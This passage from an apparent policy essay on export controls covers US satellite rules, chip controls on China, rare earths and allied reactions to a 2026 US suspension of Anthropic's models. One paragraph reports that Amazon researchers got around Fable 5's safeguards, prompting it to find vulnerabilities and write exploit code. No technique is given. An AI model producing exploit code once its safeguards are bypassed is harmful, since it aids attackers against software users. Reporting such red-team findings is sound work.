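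L depends on what the target would have done anyway. A threat to withhold a technology has little effect if the target is about to finish its own version, so the government making the threat has good reason to use it while it still works.

### American satellites after 1999

The chip controls are still in progress, but similar US controls on satellites have already run their full course. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, allegedly helped the Chinese diagnose this failure and an earlier one, and some in Washington feared that their advice would improve China's missiles. Congress responded in 1998 by putting commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons, with effect from 1999.

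The rules reached beyond China. According to Milbank's *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress*, a foreign product that contains a single ITAR-controlled item also falls under ITAR. A French company that used one controlled American part in a satellite therefore needed Washington's permission to export the satellite and could not launch it on a Chinese rocket.

Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer, began to market a satellite without American parts as "ITAR-free". Its market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review. Buyers of such satellites could use Chinese rockets, which US export rules effectively closed to satellites with American parts. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* reports that the Chinese bid for one European launch was as much as 40% below those of Western competitors.

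Other customers worried about delay more than refusal. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) used a survey of 274 American space companies and business units, of which 202 replied. The State Department denied fewer than 1% of their licence applications between 2003 and 2006, but the companies said ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales, mostly because licences took so long. An executive at Com Dev, a Canadian maker of satellite parts, told Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that the delays were unacceptable and that "we have reduced our dependence on the U.S. supply chain".

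The American share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 42% in 2002–06. Breaking Defense cited a steeper fall, from about 70% to below 30% by 2008, and an industry estimate of $21 billion in lost revenue over ten years. An earlier Space Review article, based on conversations with satellite executives, put the losses at $2.5 billion to $6 billion.

In January 2013 President Obama signed a law that ended the requirement to treat every satellite as a weapon. In November 2014 most commercial satellites moved to the Commerce Department's milder rules, but the ban on sales to China stayed.

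John Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020) argues that reformers exaggerated how much of the decline the rules caused. The American share was back up to 69% in 2013, before the reform took effect. The sharpest fall came in the early 2000s, around the time of the dot-com crash and the 2001 recession, when the whole industry was struggling. The satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar both went bankrupt between 1999 and 2002.

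Those two companies distort the comparison in another way. In the late 1990s they launched many small, mostly American-built satellites into low orbits, which made the American share look unusually high just before the rules changed. The Air Force Research Laboratory found that the American share of all commercial communications satellites launched fell from 84% in 1994–98 to 65% in 2002–06, while the American share of large satellites in geostationary orbit fell from 72% to 62%. The American share of the commercial launch market halved over roughly the same period, which the laboratory attributed mainly to price competition and the end of the big low-orbit projects.

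Hoffner's figure of 69% is less reliable than it appears because the revenue statistics include satellites that governments buy. A few expensive American military satellites in one year could raise the American share even if no foreign customers came back. The fall from 63% to 42% has the same problem. The count of geostationary satellites is the best of these measures, and it suggests a loss of about ten percentage points, partly caused by ITAR.

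The substitute turned out to contain controlled American parts. In 2013 Thales Alenia Space, Alcatel's successor, dropped the claim that its satellites were free of ITAR. According to SpaceNews, the company had learned from the State Department that American suppliers had been misclassifying controlled parts since around 2000. By then about half a dozen Thales-built satellites and payloads had flown on Chinese rockets.

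The loss of buyers whom the controls were never meant to target may have done more lasting damage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) surveyed 3,780 organisations, 995 of which exported space products under the controls. They estimated their lost sales at between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009–12. This is less per year than in the earlier survey, although far more exporters took part. But 257 organisations said foreigners had been designing out American parts or avoiding them. One respondent said customers in allied countries would do anything to avoid ITAR, and called itself "the supplier of last choice". Companies answering such surveys want looser rules, so they have a reason to complain.

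Nobody seems to have measured what the United States gained from the export rules. Hoffner called for research into whether they slowed China's space programme. Without an answer, the case shows only what the United States lost.

### What controls do to the companies that obey them

In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured American companies' losses by comparing companies rather than surveying them. They recorded when the Commerce Department added Chinese organisations to three of its control lists, including the Entity List, to which Huawei was added. They then used a database of supply relationships to find American companies that had been selling to those organisations. They compared these with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had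 no customer on the lists. Most comparisons run from three years before a listing to three years after.

Within 20 trading days of a listing, the affected suppliers' shares fell 2.5% more than expected from overall market movements. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion across all 156. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6% relative to the comparison group.

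The suppliers also pulled back from China further than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. They may have feared that these customers would be listed next, or would pass the goods on to a company that was already listed. They did not make up for the loss by finding new customers at home or in friendly countries.

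The fall in revenue is surprisingly large, given that Chinese firms made up only 9.4% of the average affected supplier's customers. It is plausible if those customers were unusually big, but the estimate may also reflect other factors. The study leaves out 17 cases in which the supplier's share price reacted more strongly to a later listing than to the first. Including them makes the results noisier but broadly the same.

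These results give some support to Cai's prediction that American competitiveness would decline. The suppliers cut staff but did not significantly cut capital spending, which suggests that they still expected to grow. However, capital spending excludes most research, where a loss of competitiveness would start.

Lost profits are only one part of the cost, and the country can still gain overall when its companies lose money. Crosignani and colleagues mention a theoretical model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which broad restrictions on semiconductors could make Americans better off overall. The New York study does not measure the value of holding China back.

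It finds that after a listing, the Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Companies in other countries that already sold to them earned more, especially those in countries allied to the United States. Chinese chipmakers, for example, bought more lithography machines from ASML until the Dutch government restricted those as well. But counting suppliers doesn't measure the quality of the new ones, which matters most for advanced chips.

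### Four years of chip controls

The Commerce Department's October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on computing speed and on how fast they exchange data with other chips, as well as the equipment to make advanced chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers legal versions of its chips with slower connections. A year later the department restricted those versions too, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had only about 15% of the computing speed of its best chip at the time but plenty of fast memory.

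Chinese customers bought the weaker chips in large numbers. Nvidia's annual reports put its sales in China and Hong Kong at $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 and $17.1 billion two years later. China's share of its revenue still fell, from 21% to 13%, because sales elsewhere grew faster. The policy therefore cost Nvidia very little in its first two years.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August it agreed to allow the sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. In December 2025 President Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which is rated at more than six times the speed of the H20.

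Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on H200 sales to China. Nvidia could send China no more than half the number it sold for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government took a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said the sales would strengthen the American technology "ecosystem".

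Few chips reached China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Kessler telling Congress in July 2026 that exports there had been "minimal". In August Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes the holdup to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology, at a time when Chinese companies needed more computing power.

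On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them and related products there in the previous quarter. If those sales included all 600,000 chips stored in Hong Kong, the average price was at most $4,000, but an H200 costs several times that. Either most of the stored chips were not part of that quarter's sales or the count is wrong.

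The model explains Beijing's refusal quite well. Within nine months, Washington had banned the H20, allowed it again and then allowed the much better H200. A buyer who had watched this would not consider the supply safe. An offer of chips does not bring q back down if the same administration or the next one could withdraw it. Beijing may also have had an ordinary protectionist motive, since every H200 a Chinese company bought was a sale Huawei lost.

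Washington meanwhile tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries, and on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop chip sales to foreign data centres that planned to serve them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The bank Jefferies estimated that the move could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said it would lose nothing because other customers were already waiting for the chips.

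If Nvidia is right, it can replace its Chinese customers, unlike the suppliers in the New York study. R in the controller's calculation stays close to zero only while chips are scarce. If supply catches up with demand, Chinese programmers may by then have spent years writing software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's.

### How good the Chinese substitutes are

According to James's headline, Chinese chips are cornering the Chinese market. Output and quality are better evidence of the industry's strength than market share. Few foreign chips can enter that market, so domestic makers would have most of the sales even if they made only a few chips of poor quality.

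Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Analysts estimated that Nvidia had sold about a million H20s in China the year before. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had slower memory than Nvidia's 2022 H100 and roughly 80% of its computing speed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei's AI chips together would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster.

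Even some of this output, like the French satellite, contained much of the foreign technology it was supposed to replace. When the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C, it found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained the processors through an intermediary, and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that there were more than two million of them.

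The controls on equipment lower China's yield, the fraction of chips on a wafer that work. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older machines to print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass adds cost and another chance of error. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the yield on Huawei's newest AI chips, which SMIC makes, had risen from 20% to nearly 40% in a year, still below the industry standard of about 60%.

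Chinese developers themselves say that they are short of chips:

- Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was.
- DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model, from December 2025, blamed the model's narrower knowledge of the world on having less computing for training.
- Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.
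- Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the rule of November 2026 "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

Chinese developers have reasons to exaggerate how much the controls hurt them, such as excusing a weak model or seeking a subsidy, but their actions fit what they say. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough of January 2025, on 2,048 of the slowed-down Nvidia chips that were legal to sell to China until October 2023. The *Financial Times* reported that later in 2025 the company tried to train a successor on Huawei's chips, then went back to Nvidia's. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical traces in leading Chinese open-weight models which suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China has never been allowed to buy. If the study is right, banned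 chips are reaching Chinese developers, who would still rather break the ban than rely on what they can buy at home.

America's large lead in total computing power is weaker evidence that the controls had an effect than Jefferies' estimate is, because American companies were also investing far more money and would have been ahead without any controls. If the estimate is roughly right, Chinese companies were about to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing in other countries, and they would presumably have bought much of it at home if they could.

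### What Beijing had already begun

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the export controls of October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and a second in 2019 with 204 billion. A 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, set targets for using more domestic components. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips for AI in 2018, before the Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List, and TSMC made the chips until American rules stopped it from doing so in 2020.

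Only part of the Chinese chip industry is therefore a result of the controls, which mainly changed who would buy its products. Before 2022 a Chinese internet company had little reason to accept a slower chip and unfamiliar software when it could order from Nvidia. Afterwards it had to find an alternative, so Huawei gained customers that subsidies had not won for it. Beijing also expanded its support. Its third semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two combined, but costs in the industry were rising and Beijing might have expanded the fund without the controls.

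The New York study offers the best way to separate the effect of the controls from that of Chinese industrial policy, because it compares Chinese firms on the American lists with Chinese firms that were not on them. Both groups were subject to the same industrial policy. They were changing suppliers in similar ways before the listings, but afterwards the listed firms turned to Chinese suppliers more often than the unlisted ones did. The controls probably caused this difference, though the Commerce Department may tend to list firms that Beijing is about to help.

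The American ban on selling chips to China gave it a reason to build its own, while the ban on selling it the machines that make chips slowed that work. The satellite rules only gave a reason to build substitutes, and they gave it to French companies that already knew how to make satellites. This difference may be why the chip controls have held up better than the satellite rules, at least until the end of 2026. China has put far more effort into making AI chips than the French companies put into their satellites, and it still does not have enough chips.

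In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine that produced the right light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If China is mass-producing advanced chips on such machines by about 2030, the controls will have given the United States roughly eight years and destroyed its strongest chokepoint. If China is still struggling in the mid-2030s, Cai's prediction will have failed for the technology where it mattered most.

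### Rare earths

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. This gives China a chokepoint of its own, so the United States has to account for retaliation when it weighs export controls.

Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, and most observers took this as retaliation for new American chip controls that month, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, but this came after President Trump had announced tariffs on most of the world and is attributable more to those tariffs than to the chip controls.

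China's broadest measure, in October 2025, responded more directly to export controls. Ten days earlier, the Commerce Department had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China then added five more rare earths to its controls and claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese material, much as the United States does with chips. Trump and Xi met within weeks, and China suspended its new measures and the United States its ownership rule, both for a year. China had forced the United States to suspend a control, which few other governments have managed.

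China has since extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, but Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the licensing requirements of April 2025 have remained in force. They cover dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for the best magnets. A two-month extension also lets Beijing renew the threat whenever talks go badly.

If the model is right, China is now weakening its own chokepoint in rare earths. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company ten years of prices at nearly twice the market rate. No American government had been willing to pay that much before 2025. Japan also sought alternatives after China held back rare earths during a dispute over islands in 2010. It funded an Australian mine, built up stocks and learned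 to use less. Over more than a decade, it cut China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60%.

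## How allies respond when access can be withdrawn

China gave Japan a reason to look for other suppliers of rare earths, but Japan has mostly been content to depend on the United States for fighter aircraft, cloud computing and the most capable AI models. Cai predicts that technological hegemony weakens alliances. Judging that prediction requires knowing why allies accept depending on a stronger state.

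*After Victory* (2001), an influential study by the Princeton political scientist G. John Ikenberry, examines what the winners of great wars do with their power. It argues that a winner is strongest just after the war, so it has a reason to trade some of its power for an order that will outlast its lead. Weaker states fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them, and they cooperate if it limits its own freedom to act, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint. After 1945 the United States did this through institutions such as NATO, which committed it to Europe's defence and gave the allies a regular chance to object before it acted. In return for this restraint, it gained cooperation that it did not have to force.

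Randall Schweller objected in a review the same year that institutions rarely stop a hegemon from doing something it badly wants to do. In his view, the allies followed the United States because they feared the Soviet Union. If Ikenberry is right, allies should start to pull away from a leader that stops consulting them, whereas Schweller's view implies that they will complain but stay for as long as they need protection.

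From 1949 to 1994 the Western allies had an institution of this kind for export controls, a committee called CoCom, which decided by unanimous agreement what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. In June 1982 President Reagan, without that agreement, forbade foreign companies to supply a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The British and French governments told their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan dropped the ban in November.

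They could defy him because the turbines were standing in European factories. A customer of a hosted AI model holds no such equipment and can lose access the same evening a cut-off is ordered. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, asked whether Britain was ready to be cut out of the latest technology. Britain would have more time if it lost American support for its nuclear force, which relies on American Trident missiles. The missiles come from a shared stock in the American state of Georgia, but those already aboard British submarines would still work the day after a cut-off. The Trident Commission, an independent British panel, estimated in 2014 that the force would last for months rather than years without American cooperation.

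### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter, which Bloomberg had seen, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.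 Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer the same night, including Americans.

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) states that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report of another motive, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said the government never raised the issue.

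Anthropic called the finding narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in statute. Its own later tests supported the claim about other models, since every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also had outside support. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the directive.

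The legal basis was new and rather shaky. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The department had never used that rule to restrict all foreigners.

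The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some members thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

On 26 June the Commerce Department relaxed the order to let listed, trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

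Anthropic had made several concessions by then. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that this blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the US government expanded early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, along with dedicated staff and computing power for testing. It also promised to warn officials quickly of serious ways around its safeguards. In his letter, quoted by the BBC and then in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Lutnick mentioned only an agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks". None of the published terms gave allied governments a say in a future suspension.

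Foreign organisations still had to wait for Mythos 5. In September Anthropic released its successor, Mythos 5.1, to vetted American organisations first. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did not get to examine it before release, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* ("Anthropic refused Britain access to its new AI model"). Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for this, but they had no confirmation, and Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI gave the institute early access to its Astra model that month, so not all American developers were shutting Britain out.

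### What allied governments said

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the directive lobbying the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Britain evidently received no special treatment for AISI's help in testing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

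In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies in health, education and security had become a critical vulnerability. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, did not address the security question directly. She said Britain's approach was to build strength in parts of the supply chain and offer "technologies that no one else can do without". Under this plan, Britain would still depend on the United States but would have a chokepoint of its own, something it could threaten to withhold in return. The allies Ikenberry describes did not need such a threat because institutions protected them.

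By August the Cabinet Office had ordered a study of what a ban on Anthropic's and OpenAI's products would do to the economy and to cybersecurity. The Russian site 72news.ru, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that officials expected to finish it within weeks. The decision to order the study shows that the suspension changed how British officials thought about the risk, but it doesn't commit the government to any action.

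The European Commission responded within two days, warning that US export controls on Anthropic should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 14 June 2026). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the suspension further illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Techzine, *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*).

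The EU's cybersecurity agency received access to Mythos at the start of June, the first EU body to do so, and lost it within two weeks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, raised the ban with the Trump administration and with Anthropic. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) reports her view that Europe needed these models to find weaknesses in its networks, and also needed to rely less on single companies and foreign countries.

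### Joining Pax Silica

Within weeks of the suspension, the EU moved closer to the United States. In late June it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative begun in December 2025 to build an AI supply chain among friendly countries, from minerals to chips. Japan, South Korea and Britain were already members. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that countries like these could keep working within the initiative on shared interests, such as protection against Chinese coercion.

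According to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), France stopped holding up the EU's entry after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls, such as those on ASML's machines. Roberto Viola, the senior Commission official who went to Washington to sign, most wanted guaranteed access to American chips and AI models. He did not get it, even informally. Leaders at the G7 summit that month had discussed a "trusted partner" arrangement, but Reiners writes that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since.

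The EU's entry into an American-led coalition is evidence against Cai's prediction about alliances, because the EU joined after losing access to a technology and failing to get a promise that it would not happen again. Schweller's theory explains this better than Ikenberry's does, if China is substituted for the Soviet Union. Europe needs minerals whose supply China dominates, and Beijing had shown in October 2025 that it would restrict them. But the evidence is weaker because Europe had few other options, and an ally in that position may join a coalition and resent it. The talks had also begun before the suspension, so the signing mostly shows that the suspension was not bad enough to stop them.

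Reiners thinks Europeans misread the episode. In his view, the administration reacted hastily to a reported security flaw with the only tool it had, and it could coerce its allies without ordering its own most profitable companies to shut down their services. He is probably right about the motive, but the motive makes little difference to a European hospital while the service is down. In the earlier model of substitution, the yearly chance of a cut-off includes accidents and panics as well as threats. The directive showed that American officials were willing to cut off allies and rivals alike.

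This cut-off did little damage. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. National Law Review warned that some businesses might still lose service because their software switched to the newest model automatically. Few European companies used AI heavily in any case. The European Central Bank found that 70% of the firms it surveyed used AI, but only 7% of euro-area firms did so intensively. A suspension of every American model in 2028 could do far more damage.

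### Where allies have spent money

The Commission's largest response to dependence is a plan for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and an expected €20 billion or more from private investors. It had announced the programme in February 2025, well before the suspension, with a goal of €20 billion for gigafactories. Brookings judges that the public commitment has since shrunk. The full €30 billion is about $35 billion, or 5% of what five American companies may spend in 2026 alone. The first gigafactories should open around mid-2028.

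Procurement rules have a similar history. The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, nine days before the directive. It would have public bodies consider criteria other than price when they buy innovative cloud and AI systems. The Act was still a proposal when Brookings published its analysis in September, and Brookings doubts that the draft would necessarily change what governments buy. If the suspension had badly frightened European governments, they could have toughened the draft or put more money into the gigafactories, but they had done neither by then.

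Purchases of American services show no sudden drop either. According to Synergy Research Group, Amazon, Microsoft and Google still took well over half of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the suspension. That figure includes American customers, and large customers sign contracts for years at a time, so it would be slow to show European customers leaving.

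Even the sovereign projects buy American hardware. Mistral, the leading French developer, now also hosts other companies' models on computers in Europe, but it increasingly relies on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft for money and customers. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, plans to train its models for robots and factories on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, whose supply Washington could restrict.

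Some European institutions have replaced American office software, for which there were cheap alternatives. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has moved most of its civil servants from Microsoft's office software to LibreOffice, which is free. In 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. A few months earlier, the Associated Press had reported that the court's chief prosecutor lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him, although Microsoft said it had not cut off the court itself.

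Fear of a cut-off leads allies to buy alternatives when these are cheap. An adequate word processor costs almost nothing, and the United States has lost some sales of office software this way. When alternatives are expensive, the fear has so far mostly changed what allies say rather than what they buy. A frontier model, for example, costs billions of dollars and falls behind within a year. The lost software sales are a much smaller harm than the weakened alliance system that Cai predicts.

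Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, could change this because they are cheap and no one can switch them off. Reiners expects many Europeans to find Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi hard to resist, even as the EU becomes more suspicious of Chinese technology. If a European company switched to them, the United States would lose a customer and a Chinese developer would gain a user. This may be the most plausible way for Cai's paradox to work among allies, though Reiners does not say how many European organisations have switched.

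Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible for economic affairs, has dismissed Europe's hopes of technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive. Reiners complains that Helberg did not address why Europe wants that sovereignty. Reiners also notes that the EU and Canada were preparing a partnership in October, partly to strengthen their bargaining position and explore alternatives to American AI.

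### What middle powers could do together

No single ally can match the United States or China in AI. *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea could keep some freedom of choice if they combined their strengths, an approach it calls modular sovereignty. They would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. They would keep using American and Chinese technology but have enough alternatives that no single supplier could stop their most important systems.

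Brookings recommends starting with AI for machines and infrastructure, where American platforms are less entrenched than in office work. China is a strong competitor there and accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. The coalition should therefore avoid competing on price and focus on hospitals, electricity grids, ports and defence, where governments care who operates a system and which country's law applies to the operator. Japan would bring robotics and factory data, South Korea memory chips and its own models, and Europe money and a large market.

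Governments could create much of the demand. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. One per cent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money offered for the gigafactories, and it would need no new taxes or joint borrowing. Companies could raise loans against firm orders, as Airbus did when airlines committed to its first aircraft. Gaia-X, a European project to build a shared cloud, never produced a competitor to the American companies. It had many members and committees but little capital, and no single organisation had to deliver a product.

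The coalition would also have something the United States needs, since American AI companies depend on Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory and Japanese materials. Brookings says allies should not use these to apply pressure, because that would provoke a confrontation, but hopes the mutual dependence will encourage restraint. These positions are hard to reconcile, because American officials will hold back over Dutch machines only if they think the Dutch might one day withhold them.

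Other proposals are less ambitious. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) proposes small groups of trusted partners with complementary strengths and regards full independence as unattainable. Chatham House suggests that middle powers work with frontier developers on smaller, cheaper models. It also considers alignment with Washington a respectable choice for a state in a strong position, such as the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American data-centre project Stargate.

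None of this would replace the frontier models soon. Brookings estimates that a credible programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds amount to tens of billions. Every member state would have to agree to a new EU tax to repay joint borrowing. In its published plan, Noetra aims to have a general model around 2028 and one for robots around 2030. South Korea has done better than most, but the research group Epoch AI counted eight notable AI models from there in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

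Europe once built a substitute for GPS, an American service that it could not stockpile. The US military ran the GPS satellites and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. In 2002, European governments released the money to develop their own system, Galileo, over American objections. It cost roughly €10 billion and started service in December 2016. NATO survived, most European phones now use both systems, and the United States mainly lost the ability to leave Europe without satellite navigation. Galileo was still useful after fourteen years of development because satellite designs last for many years, but an AI model that took that long to build would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

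For most purposes, allies may only need a model good enough to keep a hospital or tax office running through a suspension, rather than one that matches the frontier. Existing open-weight models can probably do much of that work. Cyber defence is the exception, because an agency that searches its networks with last year's model may miss flaws that an attacker can find with this year's. Mythos 5.1, which worried British officials in September, was built partly to find such flaws.

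## How a technological lead can frighten rivals into acting

Allies mostly fear that the United States will withhold its technology, while a rival also has to worry about what the United States could do with it. The lead alone can cause this fear, even without a blockade. The fear is therefore relevant to the claim that possessing technological dominance makes a state less secure, but Cai's original paradox does not depend on it.

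### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. States have no government above them to protect them, so a cautious state arms itself. Its neighbours cannot be sure why it is arming, so they arm too. All may end up poorer and no safer, even if none of them wanted a war.

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this problem is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when a state's defensive weapons look just like offensive ones. A neighbour's new fortress is not very alarming, because it cannot cross the border. But if the neighbour builds weapons that could serve either purpose, and whoever strikes first is likely to win, waiting to learn its intentions is risky.

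AI may be close to Jervis's worst case. In her 2025 article on the "Thucydides trap", Cai writes that AI built for medical imaging or logistics needs little modification to be used for reconnaissance and targeting, so a government cannot convincingly call its progress civilian. It is less clear whether AI favours the attacker. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that AI could improve cybersecurity, but they also cite analysts who fear it will favour attackers, for instance by helping to invent biological weapons.

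### When waiting looks worse than fighting

The security dilemma explains why rivals arm, but not why one of them would start a war. War is destructive, so some division of the stakes should always suit both sides better than fighting. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states may still fail to agree on one because they misjudge each other's strength, since each has reasons to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its added strength later. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause many wars by creating this problem.

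In a simple version of the argument, a leader and a rival contest a good worth 1 a year. If they go to war, the winner gets the whole good forever. Let p be the leader's current chance of winning, c the damage the war does to the rival each year, and δ the weight the rival puts on next year compared with this year. A steady income of x a year is worth x/(1 − δ) in total. Next year a new technology will permanently raise the leader's chance of winning by Δ.

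If the rival fights now, it can expect

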